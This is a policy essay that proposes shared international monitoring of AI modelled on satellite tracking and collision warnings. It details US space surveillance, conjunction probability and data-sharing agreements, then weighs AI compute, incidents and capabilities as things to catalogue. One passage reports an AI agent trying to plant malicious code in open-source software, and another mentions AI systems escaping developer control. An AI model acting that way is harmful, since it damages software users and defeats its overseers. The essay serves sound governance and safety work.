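# Shared international monitoring of AI, modelled on space tracking

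## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Space tracking means finding the objects that orbit the Earth, predicting their paths and warning satellite operators of possible collisions. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian policy institute, calls United States Space Command (USSPACECOM), a military command, the global leader in this work. The command shares some of its results through its website, Space-Track.org, where operators anywhere in the world can register a satellite and receive free messages about predicted close approaches. The site has more than 180,000 users in over 190 countries, according to USSPACECOM's *Space-Track.org Demonstration*. The US Commerce Department is building a civilian service, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), to take over the warnings. In August 2026 it was still a pilot, with more than 70 satellite owners and operators taking part,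 according to Jewett's *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (2026).

A comparable warning about AI might inform a government that someone abroad was assembling an unusually large stock of AI chips, that a developer had lost control of a system, or that a new model could help its users make a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for notifying each other of AI risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

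### Orbits, debris and the catalogue

Objects in low orbit travel at between seven and eight kilometres a second, so a fragment a few centimetres across can wreck a satellite. At most of the heights where satellites fly, there is too little air to bring fragments down quickly, and they cross the paths of anyone's satellites. An opinion article in the Chinese magazine Beijing Review (2025) warned that debris from one collision can linger for decades and raise the risk of the "Kessler Syndrome", a chain reaction in which each collision makes the next more likely.

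Earth's orbits are becoming more crowded. Tsyrulneva (2026), in *Space situational awareness in Southeast Asia*, counted more than 14,000 satellites and cited a European Space Agency estimate of 40,000 tracked pieces of debris larger than ten centimetres. In November 2025 the crewed Chinese spacecraft Shenzhou-20 developed tiny cracks in a viewport while docked at China's space station. China attributed the cracks to debris and mounted its first emergency return mission.

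Space situational awareness (SSA) means knowing where objects in orbit are, where they are going and what they are doing. Knowing what they are doing is mostly a military interest. Civil SSA combines the trajectories of objects with information on space weather, while military SSA also covers what an object can do and whether it poses a threat (Secure World Foundation, 2024).

SSA is useful to a satellite operator because of the catalogue, a maintained list of tracked objects with their current positions and predicted paths. Space Command's public catalogue has over 59,000 entries, including objects that have since fallen out of orbit. The catalogue-keeper is the state or body that collects the data, maintains the list and decides who sees which part of it. The World Economic Forum's *Space Situational Awareness Data and Information Sharing Principles* (2024) points out that objects in space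 generally move predictably. The keeper can therefore use today's observations to work out where two objects will be in a few days, and warn their operators of a conjunction, a predicted close approach.

### What there is to monitor in AI

AI systems have no orbits to track, so a government that wants to monitor AI has to choose what to look at. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. A catalogue of any one of these would look little like a catalogue of another.

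Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, in practice mostly specialised chips in large data centres. A training run is usually measured by its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Compute is useful to monitor because developers need it before they can build a model. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) pointed to a direct relationship, for language models, between the compute used in development and the potential for good or harm. A government that knows where compute is concentrated can therefore guess early who will build the most capable systems. Compute is the closest equivalent AI has to a satellite's orbit, because measuring it today supports a forecast, though a much less precise one. A stock of chips indicates roughly how capable a model its owner could train, but not when they will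 train it, and the owner may use the chips for something else.

An AI incident is best understood as an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or escapes its developer's control. The World Internet Conference uses a narrower definition, counting only events with consequences such as injury, property loss or disruption to critical infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses a wider notion of incident reporting that includes failures and misuse that were only potentially harmful. A warning system needs the wider sense because most of its evidence comes from near misses. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a column in the Oman Observer, describes a recent example in which an AI agent from the US company Anthropic tried to plant malicious code in open-source software. The columnist, who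 had worked in counterterrorism and cyberdefence, complained that signs of danger are often visible but nobody puts them together. A shared catalogue of incidents would be an attempt to do that. It would mostly cover past events, so its closest equivalent in space tracking is the break-up notification, which the US military issues after an object has broken up, rather than the collision warning.

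Capabilities are harder to determine. They are the tasks a system can perform, and how well it performs them under given conditions. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do rather than what it usually does. For example, a model that refuses every request for attack code may still be able to write it. Interest centres on frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The World Internet Conference deliberately sets no compute threshold for the term, because the frontier moves. A catalogue of models would list test results and would need constant revision. Evaluations can reveal a danger before anyone is harmed, which incident reports often can't. But unlike a collision warning, which identifies two objects and a time, a worrying test result doesn't show whether anyone will misuse the model, or who or when.

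### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring is collecting information. Verification is using that information to check whether a party's statement is true or its promise has been kept. *Constant Vigilance?* (Azcárate Ortega, Cesari and Revill, 2023), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, divides treaty verification into collecting data, analysing it and judging whether the state has complied. It stresses that this judgement is political as well as technical. The Aerospace Corporation (2022), a US research organisation, notes that for specialists "verification" implies a legally binding treaty, while "monitoring" frequently refers to voluntary measures.

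Collision warnings are a form of monitoring. Space Command sends them even to operators whose governments have made no commitments to it, and an operator who ignores a warning does not break any agreement with the command. I think this is most of the appeal of comparing AI monitoring to space tracking.

 Rival governments could start sharing observations of AI without first agreeing on any limits to it.

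### The argument in five premises

Proposals for international monitoring of AI have mostly taken their models from elsewhere. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the idea of a public or semi-public database of the world's computing resources, and compared it with the monitoring of fissile material and chemical plants. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes cross-border reporting on high-risk models, with nuclear inspection and the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents as precedents. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) looks to international security agreements, and Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, to a military maritime agreement between the two countries. The closest borrowing from space is Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*,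 but Intelsat was a US-led venture in satellite communications, and the essay treats it as a pattern for building advanced AI jointly. None of these starts from space tracking, and the argument from tracking has no recognised author. It needs five premises:

1. Others can observe the thing tracked without its owner's consent.
2. The harm reaches the catalogue-keeper too, so warning others serves the keeper.
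3. The keeper can separate safety data from military and commercial secrets.
4. Recipients can act on a warning.
5. Others can check the data, at least in part.

Where all five conditions hold, a state with a good view has the means and a reason to run a warning service for everyone. They hold fairly well in orbit. For AI, how well they hold may differ between compute, incidents and capabilities.

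Radar and telescopes can detect a satellite whether or not its owner cooperates. The US network cannot reliably track objects smaller than about ten centimetres, and the World Economic Forum notes that sensors alone can hardly ever predict a manoeuvre, so it wants operators to share their plans. Even so, a satellite catalogue starts with independent observations, which the owners' data then improve. In AI, at best only compute can be observed this way. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre would draw a gigawatt of power and cover an area almost the size of Manhattan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) adds procurement announcements and energy flows to the signs that a monitor could follow. None of these signs shows which model is running inside a data centre. Private companies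 also control most of the relevant data on what AI can do and how it has failed, as Chatham House (2026) observes, so a catalogue of incidents or models would depend largely on what the owners chose, or were legally required, to report.

The United States has an unusually clear motive to give foreign satellite operators free collision warnings, which are an inexpensive way to protect its own satellites. US-based entities operate roughly 75% of active satellites, by the Hoover Institution's count, so a foreign operator who fails to dodge may well scatter fragments into the path of American spacecraft. Some AI harms spread in the same way. The World Internet Conference mentions flaws in the software that runs AI agents, and deepfake fraud, as problems that can spread quickly across systems. Other AI harms don't spread this way, or don't obviously do so. Hardly anyone gains when a competitor's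 satellite breaks up in a shared orbit, but a government may see an advantage in leaving a rival to discover an AI fault for itself. A government that warns a rival about a dangerous capability in a domestic model also reveals how far its own companies have got.

The World Economic Forum says that holders of sensitive tracking data can remove the sensitive parts, release only a portion, reduce the precision, or restrict access to verified users. It also suggests asking whether others could get the information some other way, and whether the benefit of sharing outweighs the risk. The location of a large data centre passes these tests easily, since anyone with satellite images can find it. A method for defeating a model's safeguards is harder to share safely. The details a defender needs to fix the weakness are often the ones an attacker needs to exploit it, and a warning that leaves them vague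 is much less useful to the defender.

Satellite operators can move their satellites to avoid collisions, and often do. Oktenli (2026) reports in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* that SpaceX's Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in six months, compared with the nearly 50,000 that Tsyrulneva gives for the half-year to May 2024. The company moves a satellite when the estimated chance of collision exceeds three in ten million. Oktenli argues that such an estimate depends on tracking quality and modelling assumptions, and that software should not treat it as an order. Space Command likewise leaves the decision to the operator, who owns the satellite and can move it.

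A government warned about a foreign AI model usually has nothing to move out of the way, as a satellite operator would, but it can fix its own systems, block access to the model, alert banks or hospitals, or raise the matter with the other government. Preparation is uneven. In the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, about two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring risk signals, around 40% for responding to incidents and recovering, and roughly a fifth for controlling how AI systems are deployed. Warnings about a flaw in widely used software look the easiest to act on, because each recipient can repair its own copy.

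The Office of Space Commerce's *OSC & EUSST Study Opportunities for International SSA Information Sharing* notes that several independent national and regional tracking systems exist. The Observer Research Foundation describes a European Union effort to rely less on foreign military systems, and a network coordinated from Russia that pools optical sensors in more than 15 countries. Because other systems can check a catalogue, a keeper who falsified an entry would run a real risk of exposure. These checks are imperfect. Predictions from different systems can diverge widely, and the Foundation warns that operators may then wait until the last moment before moving their satellites.

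A second government could recheck a claim about a data centre with its own satellite images, but test results are harder to check. The World Internet Conference points out that the same model can yield different conclusions under different benchmarks and attack exercises, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict risk in actual use. Any competent laboratory can repeat a test on a model that anyone can download, but if the developer keeps the model private, the recipient of a warning must take the sender's word for it or persuade the developer to allow a test.

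## How the United States tracks objects in orbit and warns of collisions

### From missile warning to collision warning

The US catalogue of objects in orbit began as a by-product of missile warning. Radar crews watching for Soviet missiles had to recognise the satellites that passed overhead every day, or they might mistake one for a warhead. NASA's handbook on avoiding collisions (2026) explains that, for this purpose, the catalogue only had to predict an object's position well enough for the next sensor to find it again. The standard method for these predictions dates from the 1960s. According to *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites* (Silverstein, 2023), the US government wrote the code for it to work only with American tracking data.

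While preparing the space shuttle to fly again after Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA and the Department of Defense worked out how to use military tracking to predict when another object would pass close to it. Later, for the International Space Station, NASA wanted to know how likely a collision was, which requires an estimate of how wrong each predicted position might be. The existing method could not provide this estimate, so NASA and the US Air Force developed a more accurate catalogue alongside it. Some commercial operators made their own arrangements. From 1999, the satellite company Intelsat paid the Aerospace Corporation to watch for close approaches (Chan and DalBello, *Data sharing to improve close approach monitoring and safety of flight*).

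In 2009 Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one. The US military had been widening its collision checks since the shuttle years, and after this accident it eventually extended them to every working satellite in orbit. By about 2019, SpaceNews reported, it was sending 35,000 warnings a day and had sharing agreements with more than 450 organisations, which together operated 2,200 spacecraft.

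### How much there is to track

Counts of the objects in orbit differ. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) counts about 40,000, including both active satellites and debris, and D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and Wang (2025), in *Space Safety and Sustainability*, gave more than 42,000 for June 2025. The French tracking company Look Up has since counted a little over 34,000, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Active satellite population "rises 29% in last year to nearly 17,000"*. Part of the gap probably comes from the sources, since ESA combines American data with a Russian catalogue. Look Up counted 16,819 active satellites, of which 11,041 belonged to SpaceX's Starlink network.

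Many more objects go untracked. The US network's ten-centimetre limit applies only to low orbit. NASA advises that satellites above 2,000 kilometres should measure at least fifty centimetres in each main dimension. A newer radar, the Space Fence, can track some objects smaller than ten centimetres. ESA estimates that more than 1.2 million objects are larger than one centimetre and more than 50,000 are larger than ten centimetres, so the networks are missing some even of the larger ones. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that a one-centimetre piece of aluminium can hit a satellite with the energy of a small hand grenade. An earlier edition of NASA's handbook describes the danger from objects between about one and five centimetres as an accepted part of operating in space, because nobody can warn operators about them.

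The number of avoidance manoeuvres is also rising, though it is a poor measure of danger. Starlink satellites made 144,404 in the six months to May 2025, according to de Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* gives 148,696 for the next six months, and Oktenli reported 207,152 for the six months after that. But SpaceX's fleet has grown, and the company has become more cautious. It used to move a satellite when the risk of collision reached one in a million, and its threshold is now about a third of that. SpaceX (2026) also points out that few other operators have to report their manoeuvres, so there is little to compare its numbers with.

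### From observation to warning

Two US Space Force squadrons do the daily work for Space Command. The 18th Space Defense Squadron, in California, maintains the catalogue, and the 19th, in Virginia, looks for possible collisions.

The squadrons' data come from the Space Surveillance Network, a worldwide set of radars and telescopes. Tsyrulneva explains that radars suit low orbits and work at night and through cloud, while telescopes are better at watching the distant geostationary belt but need dark, clear skies. Most of the sensors have other jobs, so the squadrons cannot order an observation. They send each site a list of objects sorted by priority, and the site works out which of them it can detect and has time for. Military needs and crewed spacecraft come first. If the data on an object are insufficient, an analyst can raise its priority or assign more sensors to it. Silverstein notes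 that no organisation has enough sensors to observe any one satellite constantly, so its position between sightings has to be calculated.

The next step is to match each observation to an object. The catalogue predicts when a known object should pass over a sensor, and an observation that fits the prediction is added to that object's record. Matching is harder when a rocket has just released many near-identical satellites. SpaceX reports that it can take from a day to several weeks for new satellites to enter the catalogue and for the squadron to start checking them for conjunctions. In the meantime, the company relies on low, sparsely populated starting orbits and its own position data. Other observations match no known object. Improved sensors also detect old debris that analysts cannot trace to any launch or break-up, which ESA (2026) lists as unidentified.

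Once the observations are matched, a computer fits an orbit to them by finding the position and velocity that agree best with both the previous estimate and the new tracking data. It also estimates the uncertainty, which can be pictured as an elongated bubble around the calculated position, with the object probably somewhere inside. According to *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment* (Newman, 2025), no person reviews the result for most objects. Analysts step in when the automatic fit fails. NASA has only about 100 satellites to protect, so its analysts redo the fit by hand for anything that comes close to one of them.

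The computer then projects the orbit forward, allowing for gravity, the thin upper air and the pressure of sunlight. The uncertainty in the satellite's position grows over time, mostly along its direction of travel. If the true orbit is one metre higher than estimated, each lap takes slightly longer, and the satellite falls behind its predicted position by about 9.4 metres per lap (3π times the error in height). In low orbit, at some fifteen laps a day, the error reaches about 140 metres after a day and nearly a kilometre after a week. Drag adds to the error because it changes the height itself, so a mistake in the drag estimate produces a position error that grows roughly with the square of time. Starlink's *Space Safety Best Practices* identifies drag as the main outside source of uncertainty in low orbit and describes its fluctuations as hard to predict.

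Delay in processing has the same effect as a longer forecast. In NASA's example, an operator submits a prediction at noon that starts from the satellite's position at the previous midnight. If the check takes eight hours and the analysis another two, the data are 22 hours old by the time anyone can act on them.

The 19th squadron runs the collision check, called screening, one to three times a day. The check compares every working satellite with the whole catalogue, but does not compare dead objects with each other. Based on Look Up's figures, this involves more than 400 million pairs, though quick filters can discard most of them, such as pairs whose orbits never reach the same height. For the rest, software moves an imaginary ellipsoid along the satellite's predicted path and records every object that enters it.

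Screening uses two predictions of a satellite's path. One comes from the military's tracking, which cannot account for manoeuvres the operator has planned but not yet made. The other is the operator's own ephemeris, a table of the satellite's predicted positions over time, which should include those manoeuvres. NASA recommends that operators in low orbit supply seven days of predictions, updated three times a day below 500 kilometres, where drag is strongest. The squadron also compares operators' ephemerides with one another, because two satellites that dodge at the same time may steer into each other.

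Each close approach produces a conjunction data message, the standard warning to operators. It gives the time of closest approach, the expected miss distance, and both objects' positions and velocities with their uncertainties. *Conjunction Data Message* (2013) sets out the international format, which space agencies agreed through the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS). The messages appear on Space-Track.org, at least until TraCSS takes over the service. An operator without an account can receive an emergency email if Space Command has an address for it.

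The ellipsoid is far larger than any satellite, so most of these messages describe harmless passes, and the operator has to work out which ones matter. Under NASA's *Step 2*, a guide to this part of the process, a collision probability above one in ten million deserves attention for the agency's own satellites, and one above one in 10,000 requires action. Much of the industry also uses one in 10,000 as the threshold for moving a satellite.

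Even this threshold is cautious. NASA considered a satellite 700 kilometres up, surrounded by an imaginary sphere with a radius of 20 metres. Catalogued debris would enter the sphere about once in 160 years, yet the operator would have reason to manoeuvre a few times a year. Almost all of those manoeuvres would be unnecessary, but the operator could not know in advance which ones.

An operator who decides to move a satellite usually fires its thrusters. A satellite without thrusters can sometimes turn to change its drag. NASA advises choosing a manoeuvre that lowers the probability of a collision to about three in a million, and having the new path screened against the full catalogue before carrying it out, in case it leads towards something else. If the object being avoided is also a working satellite, the two operators need to agree on which will move, and the other should hold its course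 until the danger has passed.

### Two grades of catalogue

Anyone with a Space-Track account can download the public orbital data, which describe each orbit in two lines of numbers. A simplified model uses these numbers to predict positions. The High Accuracy Catalog, which the squadrons use for screening, models the forces on an object in more detail and includes the uncertainty in its position. The military does not publish this catalogue. Operators see its data mainly through conjunction data messages, which cover only objects that come near their own satellites.

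The public data are good enough for choosing an orbit or seeing roughly what else is nearby, but not for deciding whether to move a satellite. NASA cites tests showing errors of between 600 metres and three kilometres in the first 72 hours, which is when operators make most of their decisions. Some public entries are better because the military derives them from its more accurate orbits, but users cannot easily tell which ones.

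The lack of any uncertainty figure also means that an operator can calculate how far apart two objects should pass but not how likely they are to collide. Distance alone is a poor guide to that risk. When NASA compared past conjunctions above and below the one-in-10,000 threshold, the predicted miss distances for those above it ranged from less than 100 metres to more than ten kilometres. To catch 95% of these by distance alone, an operator would have to react to every predicted pass within ten kilometres, including more than half of the conjunctions below the threshold.

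### How poor data can hide a danger

A collision probability depends on the combined size of the two objects, the predicted distance between them and the uncertainty in that prediction. Objects in low orbit typically meet at around ten kilometres a second, so the encounter is over almost at once. Analysts can therefore treat it in two dimensions, using the plane perpendicular to the direction in which one object approaches the other. In this plane, the predicted miss has two components, x and y, with uncertainties σx and σy. The objects collide if the true distance between them in the plane is less than their combined radius, R.

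The uncertainty takes the form of a bell-shaped hill centred on the predicted miss. The chance of a collision is the part of the hill that lies over a circle of radius R around zero distance. When the circle is small compared with the hill, one can multiply the height of the hill at that point by the circle's area, πR², which gives

P = R²/(2·σx·σy) · exp(−½(x²/σx² + y²/σy²))

For example, two objects might have a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss of 300 metres, all of it along x. With uncertainties of 200 metres along x and 50 metres along y, the fraction in front of the exponential is 100/20,000, or 0.005. The exponential is about 0.32, since the miss is 1.5 times the uncertainty along x. The collision probability is about 1.6 in 1,000, sixteen times the common threshold, so most operators would move their satellite.

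Now suppose that the sensors have hardly observed one of the objects, so both uncertainties are ten times larger, but the predicted miss is the same. The exponential rises almost to 1, because 300 metres is now small compared with the uncertainty. But the fraction in front falls a hundredfold, so the probability is about 5 in 100,000. This is below the threshold, so an operator who follows the rule would not manoeuvre.

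| Uncertainty along x and y | Estimated chance of collision | Action at a 1-in-10,000 threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 m and 15 m | about 2 in 10 million | none |
| 200 m and 50 m | about 1.6 in 1,000 | move |
| 2,000 m and 500 m | about 5 in 100,000 | none |

The top and bottom rows lead to the same decision for opposite reasons. With uncertainties of 60 and 15 metres, the tracking is good enough to show that the objects will almost certainly miss. With uncertainties of 2,000 and 500 metres, the objects could be almost anywhere within a large area, so the estimated chance of a collision is small, but the poor data have not made the pass any safer. Analysts call this effect probability dilution, and in this example it hides the danger once the uncertainties are about seven times larger than in the middle row. If the predicted miss stayed at 300 metres while the tracking improved, the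 estimate would rise about thirtyfold and then fall sharply.

A low probability therefore means little unless the operator also knows how good the data are, and NASA advises checking this before acting on a message. One warning sign is a prediction that covers a longer period than the observations used to calculate the object's orbit. More tracking can improve the data, which is one reason to send predictions to the squadrons days ahead, while they still have time to direct more sensors at the object.

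The probability also depends on the assumed size, rising with the square of R. Newman explains that the military generally uses default sizes of five metres for a satellite, three for a rocket body and one for a piece of debris. NASA knows the actual dimensions of its own satellites. If R in the middle row were five metres instead of ten, the probability would drop to about 4 in 10,000. Two organisations can therefore calculate quite different probabilities for the same pass without either making a mistake.

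### How far three of the premises hold in orbit

The argument from space tracking assumes that others can observe an object without its owner's consent. This is mostly true of debris and dead satellites, which cannot change course to avoid being found. But by Look Up's count, roughly half of tracked objects are active satellites. Not all of these can manoeuvre, but if a satellite can, a good forecast of its path depends on its owner. SpaceX complains that many operators share no ephemerides (predicted paths), and names Chinese and Russian operators in particular. Others have uploaded physically impossible predictions, including paths that would take a satellite in a stable orbit back down to Earth.

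No single country's network detects everything in orbit. In 2025, networks other than the American one identified most of the fragments from new break-ups, according to ESA. Governments and companies are closing some of the gap by adding their own sensors, but the United States, which keeps the main catalogue, still depends to some extent on what others observe and choose to share.

The premise that the country keeping the catalogue is harmed too has better support. Five of the ten objects that Starlink satellites most often moved to avoid in the latest half-year were Chinese satellites, which together caused about 7,000 manoeuvres. Debris from one country's launches can also hit another country's satellites. Silverstein recounts that in 2021 the 18th squadron identified a collision between a Chinese satellite, YunHai 1-02, and a small piece of debris from a Russian launch. It was the fifth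 confirmed collision between catalogued objects. ESA's statistics on close approaches in 2025 still have separate categories for fragments of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251.

Debris stays in orbit longer at higher altitudes. In 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites at about 480 kilometres, adding some 1,500 catalogued fragments, and NASA expected most of them to fall out of orbit by 2024. A country whose few satellites all fly that low would have less reason than the United States to run a warning service for everyone.

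Only some recipients can act on a warning. An operator can avoid debris if its satellite has thrusters and it gets good data in time. When two working satellites might collide, only one needs to move, and SpaceX usually moves its own. Outside special arrangements, other operators moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than twenty times in six months. SpaceX also moves its satellite when it cannot find anyone to contact about a high-risk pass.

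A warning cannot prevent a collision if neither object can move. In April 2021 the European Union's tracking service calculated a one-in-five chance that a dead weather satellite would hit a spent rocket stage. Other analysts put it at one in fifty. Any operator would have moved a working satellite at a far lower risk than either estimate, but neither of these objects could move. They passed each other without touching.

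## What space data-sharing agreements give and require

No treaty obliges a government to share what it knows about other countries' satellites. The closest is Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which states agree to report on their own activities in space "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Pavesi (2021) points out in *Reconciling SSA Data Sharing Legal Practices through a Comparative Approach* that this vague wording leaves each state to decide what to report and when. The United States therefore sets its own terms for sharing its tracking data.

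The United States has shared some of its space-tracking data since the 1950s, according to Chow's *Space Situational Awareness Sharing Program* (2011), but it began to formalise the practice only in 2004, with a pilot programme for companies and foreign governments. Congress made the programme permanent in October 2009, eight months after the Iridium and Cosmos satellites collided. 10 U.S.C. § 2274, *Space situational awareness services and information*, allows the Secretary of Defense to provide tracking services to anyone outside the federal government, including foreign governments and companies, and to obtain data from them. Every recipient must first sign an agreement in which it promises not to pass on the data, or any analysis of them, without the Secretary's approval, to pay if the Secretary decides to charge, and to accept any other terms the Secretary considers necessary.

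### Three levels of access

The lowest level is a free Space-Track.org account, which is open to anyone. It gives access to the public catalogue and, for operators, warnings about their own satellites. Operators can upload their ephemerides in return, but people who only view the catalogue supply little beyond contact details. Section 2274 does not exempt free accounts, so on its face the ban on redistributing data applies to them too.

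The next level is a standard agreement with Space Command, for governments and organisations that need more than the website offers. U.S. Space Command's *USSPACECOM signs 100th commercial agreement to share space data, service* (2021) describes the help partners can request with launches, manoeuvres, retiring old satellites, malfunctions and radio interference. Partner countries also send the command data from their own sensors. The law allows the Secretary to obtain such data but does not set how much a partner must supply, so the amount depends on each agreement. If a company or foreign government holds data back because it fears disclosure, the Secretary must tell the congressional defence committees within 60 days.

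The recipient bears nearly all the risk, because the United States and any person or company acting for it are immune from lawsuits over the service, even if the military broke the rules of § 2274 in providing it. Pavesi is also troubled by the open-ended promise to accept further terms, because the recipient agrees in advance to restrictions it has not seen.

The service also depends on American security interests. Until the end of 2023 the Secretary could share data whenever this was consistent with those interests, but since January 2024 the Secretary may share only what is necessary to meet them. Pavesi warned before the change took effect that it could allow the United States to end the programme. Read strictly, the new test would rule out a warning that helped only a foreign operator, but few warnings are like that because debris threatens American satellites too.

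At the highest level, close allies work inside the American system. *Space Operations* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how this works. Under Operation Olympic Defender, Space Command runs combined operations with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom from a centre in California. New Zealand, France and Germany joined the operation in 2024. In February 2024, seven exchange officers from three countries were working at Space Command itself. Allies contribute equipment and people as well as data. British personnel operate a missile-warning radar at Fylingdales that also tracks satellites, and one of Japan's navigation satellites carries an American sensor.

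An ally cannot simply apply for this level, as a company can for a standard agreement. Secrecy rules, more than any data licence, govern what its officers may pass on. The immunity in § 2274 is broad enough to cover this exchange too. However, several foreign officials told GAO that they struggled to find the right contact in the US Department of Defense, and the department had set no specific milestones for bringing allies into its space operations.

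### Who has signed

Portugal signed U.S. Space Command's 117th data-sharing agreement in July 2020, according to the command's *USSPACECOM adds Portugal* (2020). A year later the command signed its 100th commercial agreement, with the non-profit Libre Space Foundation. By then it also had agreements with 26 countries, two intergovernmental organisations and three academic institutions, for a total of 131. SpaceNews's earlier figure of more than 450 organisations probably included looser arrangements.

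GAO counted 33 countries with space data-sharing agreements with the United States in July 2025, and the United States was negotiating one with Nigeria. The list includes Japan and most of the larger NATO members, but also India, Qatar, Thailand and Uruguay. China and Russia are not on it.

Some of these countries have little tracking data to offer. Defense Department officials told GAO that the law is meant to support flight safety, but that the agreements have helped start cooperation with countries that have not traditionally invested in military space systems. Space Command's announcement about Portugal also listed deterring aggression among the benefits. The number of agreements therefore reflects diplomacy as well as data exchange.

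### TraCSS as a service

In June 2018 President Trump told the Commerce Department, in Space Policy Directive 3, to take over collision warnings for civil and commercial operators so that the military could concentrate on defence. The department's Office of Space Commerce built a service called TraCSS to issue the warnings. It began with a group of test users in September 2024 and was due to open to all operators in January 2026, but budget uncertainty has kept it in its pilot phase.

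The TraCSS pilot has nevertheless grown quickly, from 17 organisations in February 2026 to 52 in June and 94 by December. Those 94 together operated more than 15,635 satellites, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026). If Look Up's count of active satellites is comparable, TraCSS already covers around nine in ten of them, largely because SpaceX is a pilot user.

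For now TraCSS runs alongside Space-Track.org. The military intends to stop providing routine warnings eventually but will keep the authoritative catalogue, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The military gives TraCSS only unclassified data, as Breaking Defense's *Not a one way street* (2024) explains, and handling rules restrict the sharing of some of it with private operators.

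The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Data and Information Policy* (2025) is much more open than § 2274. It puts most of the data in the public domain, so that anyone can use them without an account:

| Information | Who can see it |
| --- | --- |
| Public catalogue, satellites' characteristics, notices of high-risk conjunctions | anyone |
| Operators' predicted paths and planned manoeuvres | anyone |
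| Full conjunction data messages | the operators involved and the governments of countries affiliated with the satellites |
| Operators' emergency contacts | registered operators and governments, and other tracking systems |
| Manoeuvres an operator is only considering, reports of malfunctions | US government bodies |

Operators must supply contact details and basic facts about their satellites when they register. The office encourages but does not require them to add predicted paths and planned manoeuvres, and anything they add becomes public. SpaceX's complaint that other operators do not share predicted paths would be somewhat weaker if those operators joined and followed this advice.

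TraCSS also publishes its own predictions for objects in the catalogue, updated once a day and made with a more accurate method than the one behind the public two-line data. Like the two-line data, they come without uncertainties, so outsiders still cannot calculate a collision probability.

### What a government account shows

Governments can register too. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Goes Global* (2026) announced the first two government accounts, for the United Kingdom and Australia, in June 2026. By December there were 14, with the addition of Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. GAO's list of 33 countries with military agreements did not include Egypt, Singapore or Switzerland, so the civil service may be reaching governments that the military programme had not.

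Each country has one account, which several of its agencies can use. To get it, the government supplies contact details and a list of the satellites affiliated with the country. A satellite can qualify if its operator has its headquarters there, or if the country registered it with the United Nations or licensed its launch, radio use or imaging. One satellite can therefore appear in several countries' accounts.

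The account shows a government:

- the ephemerides that operators of its affiliated satellites have supplied;
- the full conjunction data messages for those satellites;
- a dashboard that highlights their high-risk conjunctions;
- emergency contacts for other registered users.

The ephemerides are already public, so a government mainly gains the full messages and the contacts. It gets the full messages for other countries' satellites only if it shares an affiliation with them. It does not receive the underlying radar and telescope measurements, or any assessment of what a foreign satellite is doing. The account is read-only, so a government that operates satellites needs a separate operator account to submit data about them.

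All users accept the service "as is". The office does not guarantee error-free data or continued access, and its obligation to keep the service running depends on funding from Congress. It disclaims liability for what third parties do with the data that users submit, and the United States is immune from suit, as it is under the military agreements.

### When two systems disagree

The European Union has its own warning service, EU Space Surveillance and Tracking (EU SST). Five countries started it in 2016, and 19 now take part. It uses about 70 sensors and helps protect more than 700 satellites, according to The Brussels Times' *EU space-tracking scheme marks 10 years as orbital collision risks rise* (2026). Operators outside the EU have been able to use it since 2023, so the same operator may receive different answers from two official sources. Matt Hejduk of the Aerospace Corporation told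 Breaking Defense (2023) that having two sources leaves an operator unsure which is right.

Hejduk worked on the first joint study by the Office of Space Commerce and EU SST, which tested whether sharing observations would bring the two sides' results closer together. The teams chose 12 satellites at low, medium and geosynchronous altitudes and exchanged radar and telescope measurements for two months in the summer of 2022. They then compared the results from each side's data alone with those from the combined data.

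Combining the data made the orbits more accurate. More importantly, in Hejduk's view, it made the two sides' predictions consistent. The American network has many more radars, while the European one has more telescopes, including some in the Southern Hemisphere, so each filled gaps in the other. The study covered only twelve satellites and did not test whether operators would have made better decisions.

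It also took a long time to arrange. Space Command and the 18th Space Defense Squadron had to approve the release of the American measurements, which was slow even for so few satellites. The teams then needed several months to calibrate the data and read each other's formats. A defence official told Breaking Defense that the military worried that detailed measurements could reveal how precisely it tracks foreign satellites, as well as expose its own secret ones. This is a problem for the premise that a catalogue-keeper can separate safety data from secrets. The military can do so fairly easily with a finished warning, but the precision that makes raw measurements useful for safety is also something it wants to keep secret.

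The Office of Space Commerce's 2024 *TraCSS-EU SST Joint Studies & Service Comparison* reports that the two systems offer largely the same collision avoidance services. The main differences were that only TraCSS would check an operator's routine manoeuvres in advance or take reports of malfunctions.

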